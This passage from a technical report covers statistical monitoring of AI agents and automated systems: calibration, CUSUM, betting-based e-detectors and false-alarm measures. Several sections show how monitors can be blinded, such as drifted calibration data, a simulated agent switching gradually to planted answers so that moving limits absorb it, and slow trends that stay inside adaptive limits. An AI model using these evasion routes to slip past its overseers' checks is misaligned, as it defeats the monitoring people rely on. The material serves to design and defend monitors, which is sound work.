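2. Draw an artificial calibration set of the same size from it, and estimate the mean again.
3. For a chart that uses the new mean, compare the trigger an operator would set from the artificial data with the trigger that really gives a run length of 100 under the distribution from step 1.
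4. Repeat many times, and raise the real trigger by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the repetitions.

The resulting chart has an average run length of at least 100 with about 90% probability. Gandy and Kvaløy describe the added detection delay as modest. Their method assumes independent observations, so a trading desk would have to resample the individual steps and recompute the overlapping windows. A longer calibration period also helps, but slowly. Estimating the spread to within 10% takes about 50 separate windows, or 1,000 steps in the trading example.

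The calibration must also imitate the comparison that the monitor makes in use. Narayanan and Nagaraj represent each reasoning trace as a list of 128 numbers. For agents in the highest risk tier, they measure the distance between the average of 500 validated traces and the average of the latest 100. A common shortcut sets the limit by splitting the 500 validated traces in half and comparing the halves. The squared distance between two averages is proportional, by chance alone, to the sum of one over each sample size:

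Split halves: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

In use: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

An unchanged agent's distances during monitoring are therefore about 50% larger than the split-half distances used to set the limit. With 128 dimensions, chance distances vary by only about an eighth of their average, so the 95% limit is about 20% above the split-half average, and most windows from an unchanged agent exceed it. In simulations with synthetic vectors, unchanged agents in this tier exceeded the limit about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the limit using one sample of 500 and one of 100, the tier's three unchanged agents stayed within it.

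### Drifted data in the calibration period

A vendor's update may arrive before calibration ends, so that part of the supposedly normal data comes from the new policy. Suppose that, ignoring noise, the statistic is 0 under the old policy and δ under the new one, and that a fraction ε of the calibration data is already drifted. The mean of the calibration data is then εδ and the standard deviation is δ√(ε(1 − ε)). The trigger level is

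εδ + kδ√(ε(1 − ε))

The drift stays hidden if this is above δ. Dividing by δ and rearranging gives k√(ε(1 − ε)) > 1 − ε, and squaring both sides leaves

ε > 1/(1 + k²)

The limit is 10% for k = 3 and 5.9% for k = 4. When k = 3 and exactly 10% of the data has drifted, the mean is 0.1δ and the standard deviation is 0.3δ, so the trigger is 0.1δ + 3 × 0.3δ = δ.

The size of the drift cancels out of the condition. A change ten times as large raises the trigger ten times as much, so even a very large change can go undetected. Operators choose a larger k to avoid false alarms, but this makes the monitor easier to blind. The formula is a case of Cantelli's inequality, by which at most a fraction 1/(1 + k²) of any data set can lie k or more standard deviations above its own mean.

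Noise lowers the tolerable fraction further because it adds to the spread. For the passive trading monitor, with a true trigger of about 0.35 and a drifted level of 0.45, about 3% (five windows out of 180) is enough.

One remedy is to use estimates that a minority of unusual values can't move far. The median replaces the mean, and the median absolute deviation, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation of normal data, replaces the standard deviation. If 10% of the data has drifted far upward, a limit set three estimated standard deviations above the median is about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean of the undrifted data, however large the drift. These estimates fail once half of the data has drifted.

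Robust estimates have a drawback when normal behaviour has more than one mode. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied models that predict the movements of nearby road users. The models' errors fell into a low mode and a high mode, with 6% to 42% in the high mode depending on the model and data set. With a median-based limit, a monitor could treat the high mode as contamination and raise an alarm every time a car enters difficult traffic. A limit based on the mean and standard deviation could be so high that the monitor misses a real change during easy driving.

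Guo and Su estimate which mode is active and use a separate threshold for each. They estimate the mode from the current error alone, so a real change that raises the errors could look like a switch to the high mode. An institution that knows why its system behaves differently at certain times, such as at month-end or during market stress, can instead calibrate a threshold for each condition and use the calendar or market data to choose between them.

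Another remedy is to test for a change point inside the calibration period. The analyst splits the data at every possible time, compares the means before and after, and records the largest difference in standard errors. Shuffling the data, as in log-probability tracking, shows how large this maximum gets by chance. With 180 independent values, a shift of one standard deviation in the last 18 gives a difference of about four standard errors, which is usually more than chance produces. If the values come from overlapping windows, the analyst has to shuffle the underlying steps instead.

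Such a test can't detect a change that happened before the period began, so it needs support from other evidence. Aldridge and Krawciw want institutions to record the vendor's model identifier and version for every decision, so that a disclosed update during calibration would show up in the records. To look for undisclosed updates, the institution can run the probes described earlier at intervals throughout the period. A reviewer who doesn't work for the vendor or the development team can then compare decisions from the start and end of the period. This also gives some protection against someone who manipulates the system during calibration to make later misuse look normal.

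### Fixed and moving baselines

Even a careful calibration describes the system at one time, but some systems are supposed to keep learning. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five language-model agents that answered 50 questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, so the agents had to change their behaviour to remain useful.

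Helm and colleagues reduced the agents' answers at each step to a single number and tried two kinds of limits on it. Fixed limits, set from steps 100 to 300, produced repeated alarms as the agents learned, although nothing was wrong. Moving limits, set from the 200 steps before the current one, avoided most of these alarms.

They then made one agent start giving planted answers. When the agent switched abruptly, the moving limits clearly detected the change. When it switched gradually, the limits moved with its behaviour and the statistic mostly stayed within them, yet the other agents' accuracy settled lower than after the abrupt switch.

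Helm and colleagues prove that moving limits can detect a lasting shift for only one window length. After that, the window contains nothing but shifted data, and the probability of an alarm returns to its normal value. In practice, the useful time is much shorter. Each step after the change adds one drifted value to the window, so the contamination formula applies with ε equal to the number of steps since the change divided by the window length w. Ignoring noise, the trigger passes the new level after

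w/(1 + k²) steps

With a window of 200 steps and k = 3, the alarm stops within 20 steps even if the change persists, because the baseline absorbs the new data. An operator who dismisses the alarm as a passing disturbance will therefore soon see it stop. To prevent this, the operator should freeze the baseline as soon as an alarm goes off and keep it frozen until someone has explained the change.

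A steady trend may never cause an alarm at all. Suppose the statistic rises by b at every step and, again, ignore noise. The mean of the last w values lies b(w + 1)/2 below the current value. The standard deviation of those values is b√(w(w + 1)/12), because a trend spreads them out evenly. The distance from the current value to the mean, measured in standard deviations, is

[b(w + 1)/2] / [b√(w(w + 1)/12)] = √(3(w + 1)/w)

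which is about √3, or 1.73, for a long window. For any k above 1.73, the trend stays inside the limits on average, however steep it is, because the slope b cancels. A steeper trend pushes the current value further from the mean but widens the limits by the same factor. Noise widens them further, so the only alarms are chance fluctuations.

The monitor regains some ability to detect trends if the spread is held at its validated value while the mean moves. A trend of b per step then pushes the statistic past the limit, on average, if b(w + 1)/2 exceeds kσ. With w = 200 and k = 3, the monitor detects trends steeper than about 0.03σ per step but still misses slower ones.

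Detecting those slower trends requires a second baseline that stays frozen at the last validated period. A trend of 0.01σ per step stays about 1σ above the moving mean, but it crosses a frozen limit of 3σ after 300 steps. The moving baseline detects sudden changes, and the frozen one limits how far behaviour can drift in total before someone examines it. A frozen baseline flags legitimate learning too, so its alarms should trigger a review instead of an automatic shutdown. If the reviewer accepts the new behaviour, the institution can certify it as the next frozen baseline.

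Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every adversary. They have proved only that moving limits can miss a slow adversary and that fixed limits raise false alarms when the environment changes enough. The proof for moving limits assumes that observations during normal operation are independent and have a stable distribution, and they acknowledge that this does not hold in their simulation. The conjecture is plausible for monitors that measure only how far behaviour has moved, but a monitor that can check answers against a trusted source has more information. In the simulation, learning kept the agents' answers up to date and the planted answers made them less accurate, so tracking accuracy would show a difference between the two kinds of change.

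### When to recalibrate

Known changes to the system are the clearest reason to recalibrate. When a vendor releases a new model version, Narayanan and Nagaraj require the institution to suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and recent monitoring data, repeat the validation, and compute a new limit before the agent returns to service. They allow no exceptions for the two highest risk tiers. A change to the system prompt also triggers validation. A bank that can't operate without the agent would need a validated fallback, such as an older version or manual processing. The bank can follow the rule only if it knows about the update, so it also needs probes to detect silent updates.

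Frequent retraining can leave too little time for calibration. If a trading policy makes one decision a day, 200 steps take more than nine months, and a policy retrained every month is replaced long before then. With replay access, the desk can run each new version on several years of past inputs and calculate its normal values before it goes live. The desk should still compare those values with the ones for the last validated version. Otherwise, a version that trades six times as strongly on cost would get a new baseline that matches its own behavior and never cause an alarm.

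Aldridge and Krawciw recommend recalibrating fraud filters much more often than trading policies, because fraud rings adapt their methods within days or weeks. A bank that processes 200,000 payments a day could collect 200 batches of 1,000 in one day, though statistics that depend on chargebacks would still take weeks.

For a related monitor of a fraud agent's internal confidence, Aldridge and Krawciw recalibrate at fixed intervals using the most recent validated window. They flag the monitor for audit if the trigger level has changed materially since the previous calibration. This catches a sudden jump but can miss a series of small steps. A trigger level that rises by 2% a month looks almost unchanged at each comparison, yet after two years it is 61% higher. The bank can detect this gradual change by also comparing each new level with the one from the last full review.

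Such a schedule works only if someone validates each new window. If the software just uses the latest period without an alarm, any drift the monitor missed becomes part of the baseline, and the fixed baseline becomes a moving one that updates monthly.

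## Rules that accumulate evidence

Once calibration has supplied a normal mean and spread, the monitor needs a rule for deciding when a run of values should raise an alarm. The standard rules differ mainly in how much of the past they keep. A small, persistent change rarely stands out if the rule judges each value by itself, but averaging everything since launch would dilute a recent change with months of normal data.

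### Three rules on one stream

Suppose an operator rescales a statistic so that its validated mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and wants to detect a rise. From step 5 onward the true mean is 1. Three rules process the same stream:

- Shewhart's rule compares each value X with a limit and then discards it.
- CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), the rule Page proposed in 1954, keeps a total W. It starts at 0 and becomes max(0, W + X − 0.5) after each new value.
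- The exponentially weighted average Z also starts at 0 and becomes 0.8Z + 0.2X.

Limits of 2.33 for X, 2.84 for W and about 0.69 for Z give each rule an average run length of roughly 100 steps.

| Step | Value X | CUSUM W | Weighted average Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 5 (change) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
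| 7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 3.2 (alarm) | 0.79 (alarm) |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.75 |

No single value comes near 2.33, so Shewhart's rule raises no alarm. The other two rules cross their limits at step 9, because several moderately high values in a row are unusual even if each is ordinary on its own.

The 0.5 that CUSUM subtracts, called the *slack*, makes the total tend to fall in normal operation and rise after the change. The reset at zero stops old normal data from building up a deficit. Without the reset, 1,000 normal steps would take the total to about −500, and climbing back to zero would take about 1,000 changed steps.

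The weighted average never resets. The latest three values carry about half the weight, and the weight on older values shrinks gradually. After a lasting change, the average settles near the new mean, while CUSUM keeps climbing. If the average is well below zero when the change arrives, it also has further to rise before it reaches the alarm threshold.

Shewhart's rule is best for large changes. With the limits above, it detects a rise of 3 in 1.3 steps on average, compared with 1.7 for CUSUM. CUSUM is faster for rises of 1 and 0.5, which it detects in about 6 and 16 steps, compared with about 11 and 30 for Shewhart's rule.

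CUSUM and the weighted average usually detect a change at about the same speed. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) compares the rules on the ratio of two measurements in factory runs of 30 inspections, with the same false-alarm performance for each. In one setting, Shewhart's rule took 7.5 inspections on average to detect a 10% rise in the ratio, the weighted average took 4.9 and an ordinary CUSUM took 4.6. In a noisier setting with a 2% rise, all three took 27 to 29 inspections, so memory helped little when the run contained almost no evidence of the change.

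### When CUSUM is the best possible rule

If the operator knows both the old distribution f₀ and the new one f₁, the amount to add at each step is the log-likelihood ratio:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log [f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ)])

For normal data whose mean rises from 0 to 1, the logarithm is X − 0.5, as in the table. The total is also the largest sum of log ratios over all possible starting points, counting an empty sum as zero. At step 10 the largest sum starts at step 5, which is when the change happened. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* describes this as a series of tests for a change, with a new test starting whenever the evidence reaches its lowest point so far.

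Lorden's worst-case delay is the average detection delay when the change time and the data before it are the least favourable. Lorden proved in 1971 that, for a given average run length, CUSUM approaches the shortest possible worst-case delay as false alarms become rare. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM achieves this minimum exactly for every average run length. These results assume independent data, known distributions before and after the change, and a single abrupt change that lasts.

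CUSUM is best in the worst case, but other rules can be faster in other cases. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reports a simulation with a mean rising from 0 to 0.5, in which CUSUM had the smallest maximum delay but the *Shiryaev-Roberts* rule was faster when the change came later. The Shiryaev-Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points, while CUSUM takes the largest. Its statistic is Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ), with R₀ = 0.

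Choosing the wrong f₁ can make CUSUM blind. If the data actually follow a third distribution g, the average amount added per step is

D(g ‖ f₀) − D(g ‖ f₁)

The total therefore rises on average only when g is closer to the expected new behaviour than to the old. For normal data, the total in a CUSUM designed for a rise of 1 decreases on average if the true rise is below 0.5. If a bank designs its rule for the earlier rise in the decline rate, from 10% to 15%, the total increases on average only when the true rate is above 12.4%. If the true rate settles at 12%, only chance fluctuations can raise an alarm. A fall in the decline rate pushes the total towards zero, so detecting one requires a second total that accumulates evidence of a fall.

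Accumulating evidence also cannot recover a change that the statistic leaves out. Song (2026) proves this in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* for independent data, when the monitor computes the statistic from one observation at a time.

### When the new behaviour is unknown

An operator rarely knows f₁. The *generalised likelihood ratio* handles this by choosing, for each possible starting point, the new distribution that fits the data best. For normal data with standard deviation 1 and an unknown new mean, the best-fitting mean is the average of the last n values. If their sum is S, the log-likelihood ratio simplifies to

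S²/(2n)

At step 9 of the example, the five values since the change add up to 5.7, which gives 5.7²/10 = 3.25. The CUSUM that was given the size of the rise in advance had reached 3.2. But searching over means also produces higher values on pure noise, so the trigger level must be higher to keep the same average run length.

A *mixture* instead averages the likelihood ratios for many possible new distributions, using weights the operator picks in advance. With a short list of candidates, both methods amount to running one CUSUM per candidate. The generalised rule raises an alarm when any one total is high enough, while the mixture combines the totals before comparing them with a threshold. Halme and Koivunen report that, as false alarms become rarer, the delay of either method stays within a fixed amount of the best possible delay.

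The cost grows when many quantities are unknown. With K unknown parameters and an average run length of γ, the evidence needed in the worst case rises from about ln γ to

ln γ + (K/2) ln ln γ

ignoring a constant. For γ = 1,000,000, one unknown parameter adds about 1.3 to the original 13.8, but 100 parameters add about 131. A bank that tracks 100 customer segments could avoid most of this cost if it had good reason to expect a change in only a few of them. In simulations with 100 streams, Halme and Koivunen found that methods designed for changes in a few streams were fastest when one stream changed. They lost that advantage as more streams changed.

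The generalised ratio also has to be recomputed for every possible starting point, so the computation grows with the length of the log. Many systems therefore search only a recent window, which can be too short to contain enough evidence of a weak change. Another option is to estimate the new distribution from a window of earlier values and use that estimate in the CUSUM formula for the next value. The estimate lags the current distribution, but the update stays simple.

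### Dependent data and gradual drift

Rules with memory are sensitive to dependence between steps. Suppose the validated statistic still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further step. The share of single values above Shewhart's limit doesn't change. But high values now tend to cluster, which raises the standard deviation of the weighted average from 0.33 to 0.51. The average is then above its limit about 9% of the time instead of 2%.

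The correct likelihood ratio uses the probability of each value *given the past*, which here depends on how much the value differs from half of the previous one. A rise of 1 in the mean then has an information rate of 0.167 per step instead of 0.5. Correcting for dependence removes the extra false alarms, but detection takes about three times as long because the stream contains less evidence of the change than independent values would.

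*GeomHerd* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to a measure of how similarly simulated traders act, to detect herding early. With a slack of 0.5 standard deviations and a limit of 4, the rule gave early warning in 52% of the runs with strong herding and false alarms in 76% of the other runs. On independent data with a known baseline, those settings would give an average run length of about 340 values before a false alarm. Estimation error and dependence probably both contributed to the high false-alarm rate, because the baseline was estimated from only 35 values and neighbouring values came from overlapping windows.

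Gradual drift breaks a different assumption. If the mean rises by b at every step, CUSUM with slack k and limit h starts to accumulate evidence only when the rise exceeds k. Ignoring noise, the delay is about

k/b + √(2h/b)

With b = 0.02, k = 0.5 and h = 4, the delay is 25 + 20 = 45 steps. Halving the slack k to 0.25 requires raising the limit h to about 6.5 to keep the same average run length, but it cuts the delay to about 38 steps. The best slack is therefore smaller for slow drift than for abrupt changes.

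Yang and colleagues also compared the rules on independent normal noise with a steadily rising mean, setting both to raise a false alarm in about 10% of unchanged runs. Both rules detected the drift in every run, with a median delay of 28 steps for CUSUM and 49 for Shewhart's rule. They call this a sanity check. It confirms that accumulating evidence helps in an idealised case, but it is little guide to how either rule would perform on a real agent's log.

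### Evidence as a bet

CUSUM's false-alarm performance normally depends on knowing f₀ or having a good sample from it. Repeating an ordinary hypothesis test doesn't solve the problem, because false alarms accumulate. In an example from *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026), checking an unchanged model every day at the 5% significance level would produce about 18 false alarms in a year.

An *e-process* replaces the repeated tests with the running wealth from a series of bets, as in the behavioural-shift audit. The wealth is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 as long as nothing has changed, whatever rule the bettor uses to decide when to stop. For example, a bet can pay the likelihood ratio f₁(X)/f₀(X). If X comes from f₀, the average payout is the integral of f₀ × f₁/f₀, which is 1.

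The audit's limit of 1/α controls false alarms because of *Ville's inequality*. Suppose the monitor stops when the wealth first reaches 1/α, and let q be the probability that this ever happens if there is no change. The expected wealth on stopping is at least q/α and cannot exceed 1, so q is at most α, no matter how long monitoring lasts.

The bets don't require a complete model of normal behaviour. A bank could use the earlier likelihood ratios as payouts, multiplying its wealth by 1.5 for each declined payment and by 0.944 for each approved one. The average payout is exactly 1 at a decline rate of 10%, and less at any lower rate. The rate can vary from day to day, and payments can depend on each other, provided the probability of a decline *given everything so far* never exceeds 10%. A thief testing forty stolen cards would break that condition, because one decline would make the next much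 more likely, and the guarantee would no longer hold even if the overall rate stayed at 10%.

### Never a false alarm, or rarely one

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, use the same kind of bet to control the average run length. Their Shiryaev-Roberts version starts a new e-process with one unit of wealth at every step and sums their wealth. Without a change, the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps up to that time, because each step adds only one unit. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 1/α, the expected number of steps before a false alarm is therefore at least 1/α.

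This is a weaker guarantee than Ville's. With a limit of 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 steps, but in a system that runs for years, a false alarm may be almost certain. Limiting the probability of ever raising one requires the stakes for all future start times to add up to no more than one unit. Later starts then get smaller stakes, so detecting a later change takes more evidence.

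The ten-step example shows the difference. With the same likelihood ratios, the statistics at step 10 are as follows:

| Rule | Guarantee | Limit | Value at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest e-process, one unit for each start | Average run length of at least 100 | 100 | 27 |
| Sum of e-processes, one unit for each start | Average run length of at least 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Sum, with stake 1/(t(t + 1)) at step t | Probability of ever raising a false alarm at most 5% | 20 | 5.3 |

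None has raised an alarm, although the tuned CUSUM did at step 9. The CUSUM's limit of 2.84 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of just 17, but it is valid only if the normal distribution is known. The sum is always at least as large as the largest e-process, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when both use the limit 1/α.

If the change came at step 1,000, the e-process starting there would have a stake of about one millionth. It would need about 13.8 extra units of evidence to make up for this, which takes up to 28 extra steps at an information rate of 0.5. If the e-process starting at each step instead gets a stake of one unit, the guarantee adds no such penalty for a late change.

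Shin and colleagues applied an e-detector to the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They defined normal performance as an average points difference of −1 or worse and looked for an improvement to more than +1. They assumed that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points, but did not assume a particular distribution or equal variance across seasons. The detector, set to have an average run length of at least 1,000 games, raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the approach to problems where the old and new distributions are both unknown members of the same class.

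These guarantees slow detection by varying amounts. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested its monitor on simulated streams in which an error rate rose from 10% to between 15% and 41%. The monitor's median delays were 139 to 1,101 steps, compared with 24 to 442 for CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts rules that were given the true new rate. Part of the gap comes from that information and part from the monitor's stricter control of false alarms, which it raised in 1.75% of unchanged streams, compared with 3.8% to 5.5% for the other rules. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting monitor raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes.

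### A monitor without a baseline

Farran's PITMonitor, from March 2026, applies these bets to probability calibration, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and what actually happens. It works as follows:

1. For each outcome, compute U, the probability that the model had given to a result at or below the actual one. If the model predicted a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the outcome was 12, U is 0.84.
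2. Rank U among all the values so far. If their distribution hasn't changed, every rank is equally likely. Dividing the rank by the number of values, with a small random adjustment, gives a number p that is uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Bet on which of 100 equal intervals p will fall into, using a histogram of earlier values of p. An interval that has come up more often than average pays more than 1, and one that has come up less often pays less.
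4. Combine the bets for all possible start times, with stake 1/(t(t + 1)) at step t. If e is the latest payout, the total wealth becomes e × (previous wealth + new stake).
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α.

Perfect calibration would make U uniform, but PITMonitor tests only whether the distribution of U stays the same. It therefore needs neither a baseline period nor a calibrated model. But it cannot detect that a model has been badly calibrated since launch, and it may raise an alarm when calibration improves. It also cannot detect a policy change that does not affect the predictions. For example, if a bank lowers the fraud probability at which it declines payments, the predicted probabilities and the distribution of U stay the same.

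Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 streams from FriedmanDrift, a synthetic prediction task, with 2,500 steps before the change and 2,500 after it. In the "gradual" change, half of the cases over the first 500 steps came from the new distribution, so the transition was more a mixture than a slow trend. The local change affected only part of the input space and expanded in three stages.

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Mean delay, abrupt | Mean delay, transition | Mean delay, local |
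|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |

ADWIN, a widely used detector that adapts the length of its window, had fewer false alarms and shorter delays throughout. PITMonitor's advantage is that its guarantee holds for monitoring of any length, but 2,500 unchanged steps are too few to test it well. PITMonitor detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. HDDM_A, another standard detector, detected only 52.5% of the local changes.

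Farran ran the rival methods at their default settings. One of them, a variant of CUSUM called Page-Hinkley, raised a false alarm in 99.6% of streams, so its limit clearly didn't suit the data. But retuning doesn't always make it work. *What Changed?* tuned several detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanged data, and Page-Hinkley then missed every change in a standard test called SEA.

### How the signal fades

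PITMonitor's slow response to local changes is related to its main blind spot. After a change, each new value of U joins the set against which later values are ranked, so the changed data gradually become part of the baseline and the distribution of p moves back towards uniform. Moving baselines have the same fault, but PITMonitor never drops old data from its comparison set, so its signal fades more slowly.

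Farran notes that detection has to happen before the signal disappears, but leaves the exact behaviour for future work. A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose m values precede the change and n follow it. For a small change, the departure of p from uniform shrinks by a factor of m/(m + n), and the information rate shrinks by the square of that factor. If the rate starts at I, the total evidence after n steps is about

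I × mn/(m + n)

which can never exceed I × m. With I = 0.005 and m = 2,500, as in the benchmark, the evidence never passes 12.5, however long the monitor runs. For an e-process starting at the change, α = 0.05 and the small stake together require about 18.6. The monitor would probably never detect such a change. If the comparison set had stayed fixed, a CUSUM-like total would on average have reached the same level after about 3,700 steps.

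The betting strategy also has to learn while the signal fades. After 2,500 normal values and 100 changed ones, the changed values make up less than 4% of the histogram. Farran suggests using fewer intervals or resetting the histogram periodically. Either would help the bets adapt, but the changed data would still be in the comparison set. Freezing that set would stop the fading but bring back a baseline period and its estimation errors.

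In the local case, the last expansion came about 1,670 steps after the change began, and the alarm came about 250 steps later on average. PITMonitor's estimate of when the change began was off by 1,839 steps on average, because it usually picked the final stage. A local change that never expanded might have gone undetected, but the benchmark didn't include one.

### Tolerating harmless changes in the inputs

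PITMonitor can raise an alarm when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model treats each kind of input as before. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid such alarms. It also ranks each new case among earlier ones and bets on the result, but it gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current inputs.

The weight is the estimated ratio of an input's current frequency to its earlier frequency. In the earlier example, payments to new merchants rose from 20% to 40% of the total while the filter stayed the same. Earlier payments to new merchants would get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0.75. The reweighted decline rate is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, which matches the rate the bank now observes, so there is no evidence of policy drift. If the mix had stayed the same and the filter had started declining more payments, the weights would all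 be 1 and the expected rate would still be 10%. Prinster and colleagues use the method to monitor the relation between inputs and correct labels, but the same arithmetic works for actions if the log contains every input that affects them.

A second betting monitor tracks the inputs alone and switches on the reweighting when they change. If both monitors raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor does, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

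On US medical spending data, a harmless shift in the patients led an ordinary betting monitor to raise an alarm, although the model's 90% prediction intervals still contained at least 90% of the outcomes. WATCH adapted to the shift and raised no alarm. Reweighting barely slowed the detection of real changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. With the probability of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, the average delay on the medical data was 116 cases with reweighting and 115 without it. A method that tracked prediction failures directly took 537 cases. Replacing the 1% limit with an average run length of 20,000 cut the delay to 102 cases.

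In the first four versions of the paper, Prinster and colleagues claimed that the reweighted ranks are independent whenever the weights are right, but they later found a counterexample with only three observations. The fifth version adds the condition that future data may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say that the correction doesn't affect their experiments. An agent that learns from its most recent interactions could easily violate the condition, and then the false-alarm guarantee would not apply.

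Reweighting can also hide a harmful shift. In the merchant example, the filter is unchanged, but the share of customers who face a 30% decline rate has doubled. If many of those declines are mistakes, the bank is now turning away far more legitimate customers, and a monitor that corrects for the new mix raises no alarm.

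## False alarms, detection delay and missed changes

Published false-alarm figures refer to different quantities. Farran bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, Shin and colleagues bound the average time to the first false alarm, and Aldridge and Krawciw report the share of time their statistics spend past the alarm threshold. These figures can differ severalfold for the same monitor.

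### Three measures of false alarms

All three measures describe a system that has not changed:

- The *share of periods in alarm* is the fraction of steps at which the statistic is past its trigger level.
- The *average run length*, as before, is the mean time to the first alarm.
- The *false-alarm probability over a horizon* is the chance of at least one alarm within a set number of steps.

If every step has an independent chance q of an alarm, the share of steps in alarm is q, the average run length is 1/q, and the probability of at least one alarm in n steps is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Statistics from overlapping windows are not independent, because a value past the limit usually has neighbours past it too. If the share of steps in alarm is still q but each alarm lasts L steps on average, new alarms start at a rate of about q/L per step. The table compares the independent and overlapping cases for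 the same share of steps in alarm.

| | Independent steps | Alarms last 5 steps on average |
|---|---|---|
| Share of periods in alarm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average run length | 1,000 steps | about 5,000 steps |
| Probability of a false alarm in 200 steps | 18% | 4% |
| Probability of a false alarm in 1,000 steps | 63% | 18% |

The right-hand column still assumes that new alarms start at random times. Exact conversion is difficult when windows overlap. *Approximation of Average Run Length of Moving Sum Algorithms Using Multivariate Probabilities* (Kar, Mehrotra and Varshney, 2009) uses a series of joint probabilities for moving averages, but simulating the monitor on validated data is usually easier.

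A detector with a long average run length can still raise false alarms early. For example, a detector that raises an alarm at step 1 half the time and at step 1,999 otherwise has an average run length of 1,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore also limits the probability of a false alarm by each fixed time. The problem is small for CUSUM and the Shiryaev-Roberts rule. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that their time to a false alarm is close to exponential when the trigger level is high, so the probability of a false alarm within n steps is roughly 1 − e^(−n/average run length).

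*An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a stricter requirement, which limits the probability of a false alarm in any block of m steps, given that none came earlier. If that probability never exceeds α, the average run length is at least m(1 − α)/α. For example, a limit of 10% for every block of 100 steps guarantees an average of at least 900 steps. The detector with the early alarms would fail this requirement.

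### How fast detection can be

The delay formula used so far, ln(average run length)/information rate, gives the shortest achievable delay only when false alarms are rare. The next table applies it to normally distributed data whose mean rises by 1, 0.5 or 0.1 standard deviations. The average run length is 1,000, so the numerator is 6.9. The last two columns use a standard approximation for CUSUM.

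| Rise in the mean | Information rate | Delay law | CUSUM designed for that rise | CUSUM designed for a rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 steps | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 steps | 31 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,380 steps | 240 | 440 |

Halving the rise quadruples the delay the law predicts. Increasing the average run length from one thousand to one million, which makes false alarms a thousand times rarer, only doubles the original delay.

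In the last row, the law gives a delay longer than the average run length. This cannot be realistic, because a CUSUM set to detect a rise does not take longer to raise an alarm after a rise than it would without one. The law assumes a trigger level of about 6.9 units of evidence. When the change is this weak, the running total rarely climbs far by chance, so a level of about 2 is enough for an average run length of 1,000. The lower level reduces the delay to 240 steps, provided that the operator knows the size of the rise in advance.

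Even a 240-step delay may be too long if, for example, an alarm is useful only within 50 steps of the change. With an average run length of 1,000 steps, about 5% of 50-step periods contain a false alarm. An ideal test with the same false-alarm probability would be designed with the size and exact start time of the possible rise known in advance. It would raise an alarm when the standardised average exceeded about 1.65. Over 50 steps, a rise of 0.1 moves that average by only 0.1 × √50 ≈ 0.71, so the test would detect the rise just 17% of the time. No real monitor with the same false-alarm probability can do better. For a rise of 0.5, the ideal test would detect the change 97% of the time.

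The small change is undetectable in practice by that deadline, but with about 620 steps, the same ideal test would detect it 80% of the time. A claim that a monitor can detect a change of a given size therefore needs to include a deadline as well as a false-alarm rate.

Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, build the deadline into the objective by counting an alarm as a success only if it comes within ξ steps of the change. If ξ is 1, Shewhart's rule is optimal. For longer deadlines, the best rule on average adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible change time in the last ξ steps and compares the sum with a threshold that depends on recent data.

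They also prove that the average probability of success equals the expected value of this sum at the alarm when there is no change, divided by the average run length. When a change is too weak to detect, each likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the sum is close to ξ and the probability of success is about ξ divided by the average run length. In the example, this is 50/1,000 = 5%, the same as chance. These results assume independent data and known distributions.

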